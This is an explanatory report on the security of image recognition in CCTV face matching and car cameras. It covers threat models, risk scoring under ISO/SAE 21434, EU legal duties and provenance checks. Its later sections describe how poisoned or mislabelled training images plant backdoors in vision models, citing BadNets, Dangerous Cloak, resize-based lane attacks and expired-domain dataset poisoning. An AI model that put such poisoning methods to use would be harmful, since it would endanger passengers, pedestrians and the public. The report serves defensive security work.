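# Security risks of image recognition in CCTV surveillance and vehicle perception

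## How camera images become decisions and training data

Image recognition software finds and names things in pictures, such as people, faces, vehicles, road signs or lane markings. Police forces, transport operators and shops connect it to closed-circuit television (CCTV), networks of cameras that film a place and usually record it. Car makers connect it to cameras that point out through the windscreen. Nearly all of this software now uses machine learning. Engineers give a program many example pictures labelled with the right answers, rather than describing what a pedestrian looks like. An automatic procedure then adjusts numbers in the program, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. The adjusted program is called the model.

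Two sets of images matter for the security of an image recognition system. The training set is the labelled images from which a model learns its parameters. Actionable imagery is the live or stored images that a system or a person acts on, for instance by raising an alarm or braking. Actionable imagery can later become training data. For example, a frame that makes a car brake this year can be used to train next year's model.

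The first example is a railway station. British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, began a pilot of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. Cameras on the concourse send pictures to NeoFace, face-matching software from the Japanese company NEC. The software compares passing faces with a watchlist of custody photographs of people whom the police or the courts want to find. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes the steps in enough detail to follow. The station in this example also detects and tracks whole people, as a larger camera network would. The second example is a car with one front camera. Its software classifies traffic signs, finds the lane and detects pedestrians, and its outputs can steer or brake the car.

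### From the lens to a usable picture

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, traces a picture's route through a car. Light passes through one or more lenses onto the image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements register brightness but not colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of filters over them. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block has one red, one blue and two green filters; sensors for cars often replace some coloured filters with clear ones. A readout circuit then converts the measurements into digital values. Many sensors do this line by line, so the top and bottom of a frame are captured at slightly different moments.

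An image signal processor turns the raw mosaic into a picture by filling in the missing colours at each pixel. It usually also reduces the number of bits per pixel, and may remove noise, correct the tone, and crop or shrink the result. These steps differ between makers, so cameras from two makers pointed at the same stop sign deliver different pixels to the model, and a security test with one camera is weak evidence about the other. The car's software also uses the finished picture to set exposure and gain, so a bright light in one frame can alter how the camera takes the next.

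At the station, the camera's position matters at least as much as its electronics. According to British Transport Police, face recognition typically needs between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and a typical two-megapixel camera can manage at most three or four people side by side. The software can therefore recognise people in only part of the camera's view, and a wanted person may be plainly visible on the recording but have too few pixels across the face to be recognised. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports an unplanned example from a police deployment in Cardiff in August 2022, when extreme heat disabled the cameras and the police put up a replacement without the usual adjustment. Faces appeared smaller and less frontal, and the recognition rate dropped significantly. It recovered only when the testers re-ran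 the footage with settings that accepted such faces.

The car's camera sends its data over a short cable to an onboard computer. CCTV video usually travels further, over a network, and the camera compresses it first. Compression typically stores an occasional complete frame and only the changes in between. It also discards fine detail that a human viewer would hardly miss but a model might have used. A computer at the receiving end decompresses the video and passes frames to the model. If the concourse is too crowded for the computer to keep up, the software skips frames, which British Transport Police warn can cause missed alerts.

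### Detection, and how a model learns it

The picture then goes to the detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and names them. Each box has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, such as "pedestrian, 0.91". The detector marks people and faces at the station, and pedestrians and signs in the car. The car also uses a related model to mark the pixels or curves that form the lane.

Those scores are a product of training. Suppose that a training picture contains a pedestrian, that a human annotator has labelled it so, and that the untrained model gives "pedestrian" a score of only 0.2. A formula known as the loss turns the gap between output and label into one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer, here −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The training program works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss,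 and how steeply, and then moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this over batches of pictures, often many thousands of times. When the score for the pedestrian reaches 0.9, the loss on that picture has fallen to about 0.11. A detector's loss also includes a term for the distance between its box and the annotator's.

Training lowers the loss on whatever data it receives, so a wrong label affects the model's parameters just as a right one does. Any feature that regularly accompanies a label, even a watermark in the corner, can become part of how the model recognises the object. A confidence score of 0.91 can be read as a 91% chance of being right only if someone has checked the model's scores against the truth on similar pictures. A check on ordinary pictures does not carry over to pictures that an attacker has deliberately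 altered.

### Tracking, matching and the threshold

Systems rarely base a decision on a single frame. Software called a tracker links detections across frames into one continuing identity. It typically predicts where each bounding box will be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the boxes the detector finds there, and joins those that agree best in position and appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) distinguishes missed detections, which can suppress an alarm, from corrupted tracks, which can attach one person's history to somebody else. The paper also notes that hiding from a detector in a single frame achieves little if the tracker recovers the person a moment later.

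For face matching, a model converts each face into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which British Transport Police call a "mathematical representation". Training of the usual kind rewards the model for placing two photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. The software has already converted the watchlist in the same way, so that recognising someone comes down to comparing two lists of numbers. A standard measure is the cosine similarity, the product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

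s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real face vectors commonly contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the watchlist photograph has the vector (0.6, 0.8), passer-by A has (0.8, 0.6) and passer-by B has (1, 0). Because each vector has length 1, A's similarity to the photograph is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and B's is 0.60. The software raises an alert when the similarity is at or above a threshold. Only A triggers an alert at a threshold of 0.7, but both do at 0.5.

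Adding a person to the watchlist adds a vector but does not change the model's parameters, so the watchlist is not a training set. A false entry can still send an officer after the wrong person, as a badly trained model can.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows the trade-off in moving a real system's threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Apollo 4, a competitor to NeoFace, on street video from 2022. In the video, 401 recruited people walked past police cameras about ten times each, making some 4,000 passes. The testers ran the video once with the walkers on the watchlist, to count hits, and once with a watchlist of only 180,000 other photographs, to count false alerts.

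| Threshold | Watchlist passes recognised | False alerts, 180,000 photographs | Estimated false-alert rate, 1,800 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 100,000 |

With 57,000 people passing and 1,800 photographs on the watchlist, a threshold of 55 would produce about one false alert. Lowering it to 45 would produce about seven, but the system would also recognise four or five more of every hundred passes by people on the watchlist. These estimates assume that false alerts grow in proportion to the watchlist, so a list ten times as long would produce roughly ten times as many. In the test, at a threshold of 50 and with the full list of 180,000, the false-alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and 0.52% overall.

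Scores from different products are on different scales. NeoFace scores run from 0 to 1, as Computer Weekly explains, and British Transport Police set the threshold at 0.64, above the software's default of 0.60. In Mansfield's test of an older NeoFace version, a threshold of 0.64 gave no false alerts and recognised 79% of watchlist passes, compared with 85% at the default with the same detection settings. The current version may do better. Neither test measured resistance to evasion. Their organisers briefed the walkers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, so the recognition rates are for people who cooperate. Mansfield notes that some people in a real crowd will avoid showing their faces, intentionally or by accident.

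### From alert to response, and back to the training set

When a match score at the station passes the threshold, the software shows an operator the camera picture and the watchlist picture side by side. The operator judges whether they match, and an engagement officer checks again before anyone approaches the passenger. These checks guard against false alerts if the operator and officer form their own views. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, reports that the police inspectorate found some officers treating match scores as entirely accurate and making no further enquiries, though this finding concerns searches of stored pictures, not live alerts. The checks don't help with people the software misses, because staff only review cases that trigger an alert.

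The pilot's results show how little an operator can learn from alerts alone. Between February and July 2026 the force scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and received one alert, a false match, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That is a very low rate of false alerts, but it does not show whether any wanted person walked past unrecognised. To measure misses, the force has to put staff volunteers on a test watchlist and count how often the system recognises them.

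In the car, the corresponding step takes a fraction of a second. Planning software combines the pedestrian's bounding box, the lane and the sign with data from any other sensors, and a control program brakes or steers. Any supervising driver can usually intervene only after the car has started to act or failed to act.

A frame may also be used later as training data. A fleet of cars records far more than anyone could label, so engineers select frames in which a score was close to the threshold, or in which the driver braked and the software did not. Annotators draw the correct boxes, and the engineers add the images to the training set and train a new version of the model. After testing, they send it to the cars, which record the next round of footage while running it. The selection rule matters for security because it determines which images from the street can influence the model.

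British Transport Police delete camera footage within 31 days, with exceptions for evidence, complaints and an approved programme of testing. There is no exception for training, so the loop from the station's camera images back to training data is incomplete. The National Physical Laboratory also used its street video only for testing, measuring the performance of Corsight's model without changing its parameters. An operator in this position buys a finished model from a company that trained it on other images, which the operator may never see.

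### Where an attacker can act

An attacker who can insert images or labels into the training set, or tamper with a pretrained model that someone else will adapt, can build a fault into the model before any camera is installed. The fault is in the model's parameters, so inspecting the cameras or their network will not reveal it.

An attacker can also target the scene itself, changing what the camera captures without touching any equipment. A printed pattern on a jacket or sign (an adversarial example) may be enough to make a model misread the image, and so may a lamp or laser aimed at the lens. Research has concentrated on these attacks. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues sorted by stage, 14 concern the physical scene, 15 the sensor and five the image processor.

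An intruder who gains access to the devices or feeds may not have to fool a model. Someone with control of a camera, a recorder or the link between them can watch, copy, delete or replace footage. One attack in Kühr and colleagues' survey injects manipulated pictures into the connection between camera and computer. The watchlist and the threshold belong in this category too, because they are stored data that an intruder could change. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) instead divides the attack surface into data, model and input. For a CCTV operator, a separate category for equipment is more practical, because the people who maintain cameras and networks seldom train models.

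An attack on a camera's input can also corrupt training data when engineers reuse the footage to train a model. A sticker that confuses a car produces the kind of unusual frame they tend to select, and if annotators label it wrongly, the next model learns from the error.

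## Setting the scope: attackers, access, harm and legal duties

No station operator or car maker can defend all of these points equally well. Security engineers usually decide where to focus by writing a threat model, which describes who may attack, with what access and knowledge, and for what purpose. The threat model also determines what later tests must measure. A claim that a camera system "resists adversarial patterns" is hard to test until someone specifies who makes the pattern, what that person knows about the recognition model, and how often the pattern has to work.

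### Writing a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets worth protecting. Gupta and Passerone list five kinds for a vehicle: inputs such as camera frames, stored data, models, outputs such as object labels and confidence scores, and the interfaces between components. The list also works for the station if the stored data include the watchlist, the match threshold and the recorded footage, which shows where identifiable people went and when.

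Attackers differ in their goals. A passenger on the watchlist wants to avoid detection. An impostor wants the software to identify them as someone else, and a troublemaker may only want to trigger false alerts that keep officers busy. Against the car, an attacker may want to hide a pedestrian or a sign, or to make the car brake unnecessarily. Vandals may want to disable a camera, while a stalker or a foreign intelligence service may want its footage and so prefer to keep it working. The goal determines how reliable an attack has to be. The passenger has to get past every camera on her route, but someone who wants to cause a crash needs only one car to brake at the wrong moment.

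Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access, and judge each attack by the access it needs rather than assuming one attacker has all three. A passer-by with a printed sheet has only physical access and controls what the camera sees for a few seconds. Someone who reaches the station's video recorder over the internet has remote access and may never visit the station. Privileged access comes with a person's work, and its extent varies greatly. A maintenance engineer can redirect a camera but cannot change the model. A contractor who labels training images for the software supplier can influence the model at every site that uses it, without knowing where the cameras are. A state service might combine all these kinds of access. It could buy the same product to practise on, recruit the contractor and wait for years.

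An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they do not, but they may develop a pattern on a surrogate, a similar model that they can inspect, and hope that it also works on the real one. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

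The parts then go into one or two plain sentences. In the station example, a person on the watchlist walks through the concourse at a busy time and wants to leave without triggering an alert. She can choose her clothes and where she looks, but has no access to the network or the software. In the car example, someone places a picture beside a road and wants passing cars to brake for a pedestrian who is not there. This person owns the same model of car and can practise on it. The station statement calls for measuring the share of walks that trigger no alert, and the car statement calls for measuring the share of drive-pasts in which the car brakes. Neither covers stolen footage, which needs its own statement.

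In *Security of CCTV and Video Surveillance Systems* (2016), Costin suggests a fuller format that sorts threats by seven criteria: attack surface, attack type, attacker type, affected component, attack difficulty, countermeasure, and countermeasure difficulty. The last two let operators use the result as a checklist. For example, an operator whose cameras must withstand dazzling can look up that threat and check whether the cameras have suitable light filters.

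### Eight attack types

Gupta and Passerone's three attack surfaces (data, model and input) divide further into eight attack types.

| Surface | Attack type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning | Changes training images or labels |
| Data | Exfiltration | Copies data out of the system |
| Model | Extraction | Builds a working copy of the model, often by sending it many queries |
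| Model | Logic corruption | Alters the model's parameters or structure, for instance through a tampered update |
| Model | Membership inference | Works out whether a particular image was in the training set |
| Model | Side-channel attack | Infers the model's design from timing, power use or similar traces |
| Input | Evasion | Alters the scene or image so that the model gets it wrong |
| Input | Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts or changes data on its way to the model |

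The three surfaces come from mapping sixteen known points of attack on biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies, onto a vehicle. The scheme therefore suits the station's face matching at least as well as it suits the car. Its categories overlap. For example, a backdoor, a learned fault that shows only when a chosen trigger is in the image, falls under both poisoning and logic corruption, because the attacker changes the data to change the model.

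The eight types of attack also require very different levels of access. Poisoning and logic corruption generally require privileged access to the data or the model, while extraction and membership inference mostly need repeated queries. A side-channel attack on its own reveals only a model's design, but an attacker who knows the design can craft an evasion attack more easily. Some defences protect one asset but make another less secure. For example, models hardened against adversarial examples tend to leak more about who was in their training set. An operator has to decide which asset matters more before choosing a defence.

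Gupta and Passerone judge the input surface to be the most exposed in practice, because a patch, a printed sign or a lamp costs little and requires no access to the vehicle's systems. Among attacks on the model, they consider logic corruption the most direct danger to safety. They base this ranking on argument rather than scores. The ranking is for vehicles and would probably differ for a CCTV network with recorders that anyone can reach from the internet.

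### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives assessors a way to put numbers on such judgements. They rate an attack's impact and feasibility separately, then combine the two ratings.

Impact has four grades: negligible, moderate, major and severe. The standard recommends considering safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. For safety damage, severe means life-threatening or fatal injuries, and moderate means light or moderate injuries. For operational damage, severe means losing a core function of the vehicle, and moderate means partial degradation.

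The standard offers three methods for assessing feasibility. Kühr and colleagues chose the one that adds up points for what the attacker needs, so a high total means a difficult attack.

| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | black-box 0, partial 5, white-box 11 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, purpose-built 7, several purpose-built items 9 |
| Opportunity | works from up to 100 m away 0, 10 m 1, 1 m 4, 10 cm 10; remote 10 |
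| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard leaves the final combination to the assessor. Kühr and colleagues number both scales from 1 to 4, with I for impact and F for feasibility, and their risk matrix follows the rule

risk = 5 × I × F / 16, rounded to a whole number and never below 1

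For example, an attack might require knowledge of the model's internals, use an ordinary printer, work from up to ten metres away and need an expert. Its scores total 11 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 18, which is medium feasibility (F = 3). If the impact is severe (I = 4), the formula gives 3.75, a risk of 4 out of 5.

Two of Kühr and colleagues' choices affect every result. First, they left out the time an attacker needs, which the standard includes, because they reasoned that most of these attacks exploit properties of the hardware. Omitting a factor can only lower an attack's total score, so if the cut-offs stay the same, some attacks look easier than they would under the full method. Second, they measured opportunity by distance and gave remote attacks the maximum of 10 points. This is defensible for a car, because an attacker who wants to alter images inside the computer must usually break into another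 component first. It would be wrong for a camera with a login page on the open internet, which an attacker can try at any hour from anywhere.

### What the ratings of published attacks show

Kühr and colleagues say they assessed 35 attack papers, but their table of ratings lists 38. The higher figure matches the 42 papers in the review minus the four that are purely about defence. Counting the table's entries gives 13 attacks rated low risk (1 or 2), 12 rated medium (3) and 13 rated high (4 or 5).

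Of the 14 attacks on the physical scene, the five rated high risk all use light, such as a laser aimed at a traffic light, a projected image, or a lamp that blinds the camera. The familiar sticker on a stop sign is not among them. All five are black-box attacks, and two need only standard equipment and little expertise. Six other attacks are rated low risk, and most of these use stickers, printed images or specially made objects. Their impact is often major or severe, but the attacker needs white-box knowledge and, in several cases, specialised equipment.

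Six attacks on the image sensor rate as high risk. Several of them put stripes across the picture by using flickering or pulsed light to exploit the sensor's line-by-line readout. The five low-risk attacks on the sensor work only at very short range. One of these, injecting false pictures between camera and computer, could have a major impact but requires several experts and several pieces of purpose-built equipment. All four attacks on image processing are medium risk. Of the five attacks on the driving software, two are low risk, one is medium and two are high.

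These results seem to conflict with Gupta and Passerone's view that cheap printed patterns make the input surface the most exposed. The two surveys agree about light and differ about print mainly in what they count. Gupta and Passerone count the cost of the finished sheet, whereas Kühr and colleagues include the knowledge needed to design it. White-box knowledge scores 11 points only while the model is secret. If a supplier built its software on a pretrained model that anyone can download, an assessor should enter a score close to 0. The same applies once a working pattern is in circulation, since the next person needs only a printer.

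The ratings also assume that the attack works as published. A high feasibility score means that an attack is easy to attempt, but finding out how often it succeeds requires tests on production cars.

### A risk table for the station and the car

The table below applies the same points to the two running examples. The scores are illustrative and depend on the assumptions set out after the table. At the station, the opportunity score reflects access rather than distance, with 1 point for areas open to the public, 4 for temporary access through a job, and 10 for a closed network. In the car example, labelling contractors also score 4.

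| Attack | Knowledge + equipment + opportunity + expertise | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station: wanted passenger looks down as she passes | 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | High | Moderate | 3 |
| Station: patterned garment hides a passenger from the detector | 11 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 18 | Medium | Moderate | 2 |
| Station: intruder copies footage from a recorder on a closed network | 5 + 0 + 10 + 3 = 18 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
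| Station: labelling contractor plants a backdoor | 5 + 0 + 4 + 6 = 15 | Medium | Major | 3 |
| Car: bright light blinds the camera | 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 | High | Major | 4 |
| Car: sticker makes the software misread a sign | 11 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 18 | Medium | Major | 3 |
| Car: projected pedestrian makes the car brake | 0 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Car: labelling contractor plants a backdoor in the next model | 5 + 0 + 4 + 6 = 15 | Medium | Severe | 4 |

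Looking down is free and needs no skill, and one missed passenger is a partial failure, so its risk score is 3. That ranks it above the patterned garment, which takes an expert who knows the detector. But if a pattern made on a surrogate transfers to the station's detector, the garment loses its 11 points for knowledge, its total falls to 7 and its risk rises to 3.

Copied footage injures nobody directly, so its severe rating comes from privacy damage, which Kühr and colleagues left out of their vehicle ratings. The rating assumes that the recordings would expose the movements of thousands of identifiable people. The 10 points for opportunity depend entirely on the closed network, which is the easiest condition in the table to change by accident. If a contractor connects the recorder to the internet for convenience, opportunity drops to 0, the total drops to 8, and the risk rises to 5.

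The rating for blinding the car's camera matches the 4 that Kühr and colleagues gave a blinding attack with standard equipment. The sticker's impact is rated major rather than severe because a supervising driver is assumed to notice the real sign. For a driverless car, an assessor should enter severe, which gives a risk of 4. A false pedestrian is worse, because the car may brake hard before the driver can react, and the vehicle behind may hit it. This attack also takes no inside knowledge, only a projector and the skill to place the image convincingly.

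The two backdoors require the same access and skill. The contractor has only partial knowledge of the model but needs no special equipment. At the station, the backdoor could let chosen people pass at every site that uses the software, which would be a major loss. In the car, the harm is severe because the backdoor could affect a whole fleet travelling at speed.

### Which attacks have happened outside research

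Costin based his CCTV review on publicly reported weaknesses and attacks. By 2016, these included breaches of surveillance systems that endangered a prison's security and exposed casinos to theft, as well as equipment sold with malware pre-installed. Both criminals and state services have broken into cameras since then. Of the attacks in the table above, copying footage is the best documented.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit organisation MITRE, distinguishes incidents from exercises by researchers and security teams. In one incident, starting in 2018, two people got past a Chinese tax authority's face verification by replacing the picture from a phone's camera with manipulated video, so they did not need to appear in front of a camera. They gained access as other people and issued fraudulent invoices. Another entry, on physical patterns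 that defeated a face identification system, describes an exercise.

There is less evidence of real attacks on vehicles. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its research centre, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues found that attacks on the AI in cars were then limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They warned that wider use of automation could change this quickly. Five years later, Gupta and Passerone's 2026 survey still takes its cases of altered signs, false obstacles and patterned clothing from researchers' demonstrations, and the fatal crashes it mentions were accidents. Its account of poisoning also relies on research papers.

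Incident databases probably undercount evasion and poisoning compared with break-ins, by an amount nobody can currently estimate. A lack of recorded attacks of these kinds is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried them. A break-in may leave traces in a log, and a stolen recording may surface later, but a passenger who evades face matching leaves the operator nothing to report. A car that brakes for a false pedestrian may appear to have an ordinary software fault unless someone preserves the images.

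### Legal duties and their dates

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the makers of these systems must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

The article does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk AI embedded in products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the trade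 body for Europe's leasing companies.

Whether the station falls under the Act depends on where it is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act covers suppliers that sell in the EU, users based there, and systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. British Transport Police's cameras in London are normally outside it. The same software at a station in Lyon would count as remote biometric identification, because it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Software that only counts passengers does not meet this definition. Police in Lyon would also face the Act's ban on live identification in public places, which has applied since February 2025 and has narrow exceptions.

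The Act exempts motor vehicles, along with some other products that have their own approval systems, from most of its requirements, including Article 15. Those requirements will therefore not apply directly to cars in August 2028, and can apply to them only through future vehicle legislation. The 2026 amendment does allow member states to set up schemes for testing AI in such products in real-world conditions, following a plan agreed between the manufacturer and the authority.

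For now, the main cybersecurity duty for cars comes from UN Regulation 155. Manufacturers must show the approval authority that they have a system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and that they have assessed and treated the risks to each vehicle type. In the EU, this has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 for the assessment. Unlike Article 15, the regulation covers vehicle cybersecurity in general, so a manufacturer's file may cover the car's network connections thoroughly but include little on attacks that use stickers or poisoned images. Reviewers should check for those attacks specifically.

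The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers cameras and recorders as products with digital elements, but excludes motor vehicles that have their own rules. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Its main requirements, including secure design and security updates during a stated support period, apply from 11 December 2027. An operator who buys cameras before then can write the same requirements into the purchase contract.

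## Checking training data and trained models for tampering

The labelling contractors in the risk table can plant a backdoor because the software supplier uses their work without checking all of it. Most suppliers do not check every image, because a training set may hold millions from many sources. Checking therefore starts with provenance, a record of where each image, label and model came from and who could have changed it.

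### What to record for each source

Suppliers of station or car software typically use five kinds of material. The table lists a suggested record for each and what that record cannot establish. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents.

| Source | Record to keep | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Publisher, version, download date and program, hash of every image and label file | Whether the publisher's own copy was clean |
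| Images scraped from the web | Address, date, hash, a saved copy, origin of the label | Whether the site's owner altered the picture before the download |
| Customer and fleet footage | Camera or vehicle, time, software version, rule that selected the frame, later edits | Whether someone staged the scene |
| Outside labellers | Who drew or changed each box, when, under which instructions, and who reviewed it | Whether a mistake was deliberate |
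| Pretrained model | Supplier, version, hash of the parameter file, list of training data with the number of objects in each class | How the model behaves when a trigger is present |

The labelling record is most useful after a failure. Suppose a car fails to detect people in a particular work jacket. The supplier can use the record to pull out every training image of that jacket and check whether the same person labelled all the images with missing boxes. Without the record, the supplier may have to relabel the whole set.

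Abad, Krček and colleagues note in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) that fleet footage can bring a stickered road sign into the training set. If the sign is labelled correctly, the model probably just gets better at recognising signs with stickers. The attacker generally needs a wrong label too, so unusual frames are worth sending to a second annotator who cannot see the first one's label.

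CCTV operators delete footage after a set period, such as British Transport Police's limit of 31 days. The hash of a frame would remain after the frame was deleted, but nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash. A supplier that trains on footage therefore has to keep the frames it used and protect them from theft.

### What a hash can prove

SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives a completely different hash if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier, but not that the earlier file was clean or correctly labelled. If an attacker publishes a backdoored model with its hash, the two will match. An intruder who finds the hashes in the same folder as the images can replace both, so suppliers should store them separately.

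In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with training data that isn't checked against hashes. Many large public datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the publisher lacks the storage or the rights to distribute the images. Users have to download the images from the original sites. Some of the domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, or the same share of the similar COYO-700M. In a simulation on their own copy, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images, and the trained model then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

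About 6.5% of the images in PubFig and 3.7% of those in VGG Face, both older face datasets, were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, came with hashes. But when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset checked the hashes. The record should therefore include the download program.

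The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. The only match was a domain whose new owner used it to show advertisements.

Six of the datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers built an optional check into the most widely used download program. A supplier that uses one of these six datasets and turns on the check is protected against this particular attack, so the $60 figure no longer applies in that case. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version came without hashes.

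Strict checking also discards many images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard two-thirds of the set. A perceptual hash, which tolerates resizing and compression, would keep more, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash. Where the licence allows, suppliers can avoid the problem by saving and hashing their own copy at the first download.

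### How poisoned images change a model

Poisoning can be described as a two-level optimization problem. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned images, P. The trainer, unaware of them, then looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest loss on P and the clean images D together.

trainer: θ(P) = the parameters with the lowest loss on D and P combined

attacker: choose P so that a model with parameters θ(P) is wrong when the trigger is present and right otherwise

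Ordinary training on the tampered images produces the fault, so the attacker never has to alter the parameters directly. Suppose 3% of the pedestrian images show a particular jacket and are labelled "no person". Partway through training, the model gives the correct label a score of 0.9 on ordinary images, for a loss of about 0.11 per image. On the jacket images it gives "no person" a score of only 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0 per image. The jacket images therefore add 0.03 × 3.0 = 0.09 to the average loss, and the other 97% add about 0.10. Nearly half the remaining loss comes from 3% of the images, so learning the jacket as an exception is one of the most effective ways to reduce it.

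Attackers rarely solve the upper problem exactly, because testing each possible P would mean training a whole model. Most choose a trigger and pair it with the answer they want. They can test the result on a surrogate model, which is easier to build with public datasets.

A reviewer can spot a wrong label by looking at the picture, but only if that picture is among those checked. If 3% of labels are wrong, a random check of 100 images has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 1%, and the reviewer would have to check about 30,000 images to raise it to 95%. In an object detector's training set, the tampering may be a missing bounding box, which looks exactly like an annotator's oversight.

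Other attacks leave the label correct and alter the image. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents one that exploits resizing. Training programs normally shrink camera pictures to a fixed size, and common methods of shrinking give some pixels far more weight than others. By slightly changing the heavily weighted pixels, an attacker can make a picture that looks like an ordinary right-hand bend at full size but shrinks to a left-hand bend with the trigger in it. The annotator correctly marks a right-hand bend in the full-size picture, and the model learns to give that answer for the shrunken picture of a left-hand bend.

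The attacker has to know the resizing method, but this is a small obstacle because 20 of the 21 open-source lane models that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods. Reviewers can catch the attack by looking at the resized images that the model receives. Han and colleagues suggest automatically comparing each image before and after resizing, but they did not test this. They tested a median filter, which smooths out isolated odd pixels, but it failed to remove the trigger.

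### From stickers on signs to ordinary clothing

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the basic demonstration of a backdoor in image recognition. They trained a detector on 8,612 images of American road signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They also added copies of stop-sign images with a small sticker on the sign, and labelled these copies "speed limit". They built three such models, each with a different sticker, and each model classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits.

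On clean images, the three models averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for an untampered model. The model that averaged 87.1% recognised only 76.3% of speed-limit signs, 12 percentage points fewer than the untampered model. This drop was a possible sign of tampering, but a buyer would have needed an untampered model for comparison to notice it.

Gu and his co-authors added their stickers digitally, and their physical test used a photograph of one real stop sign, so the study gives little evidence of how the attack works at different distances or in different light. *BadDet+* (2026), a later paper on detector backdoors, reports that attacks with digitally added triggers have transferred poorly to real objects such as traffic signs.

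Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, used real clothing from the start. They filmed volunteers in T-shirts and prepared about 500 training images, roughly 3% of the set, in which they drew boxes around everyone except the person wearing one ordinary shirt bought online. They tested the trained detectors on 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, filmed in places such as a corridor, a car park entrance, a canteen and a basketball court. The attack success rate was the share of frames in which the detector failed to box the wearer.

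Three of the detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, find and name objects in one step. The wearer disappeared from nearly every frame in most videos, and the lowest average for any type of scene was 90.5%. The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on clean images. YOLOv3, for example, scored 86.14 on the standard measure with the backdoor and 86.19 without it.

The fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then names what is in them. The same poisoned images hid the wearer from it in only 14% of frames, but this rose to 94% when the researchers also changed the training procedure. A labelling contractor, who controls only the data, would therefore have largely failed against this detector, while a company hired to train it could have succeeded.

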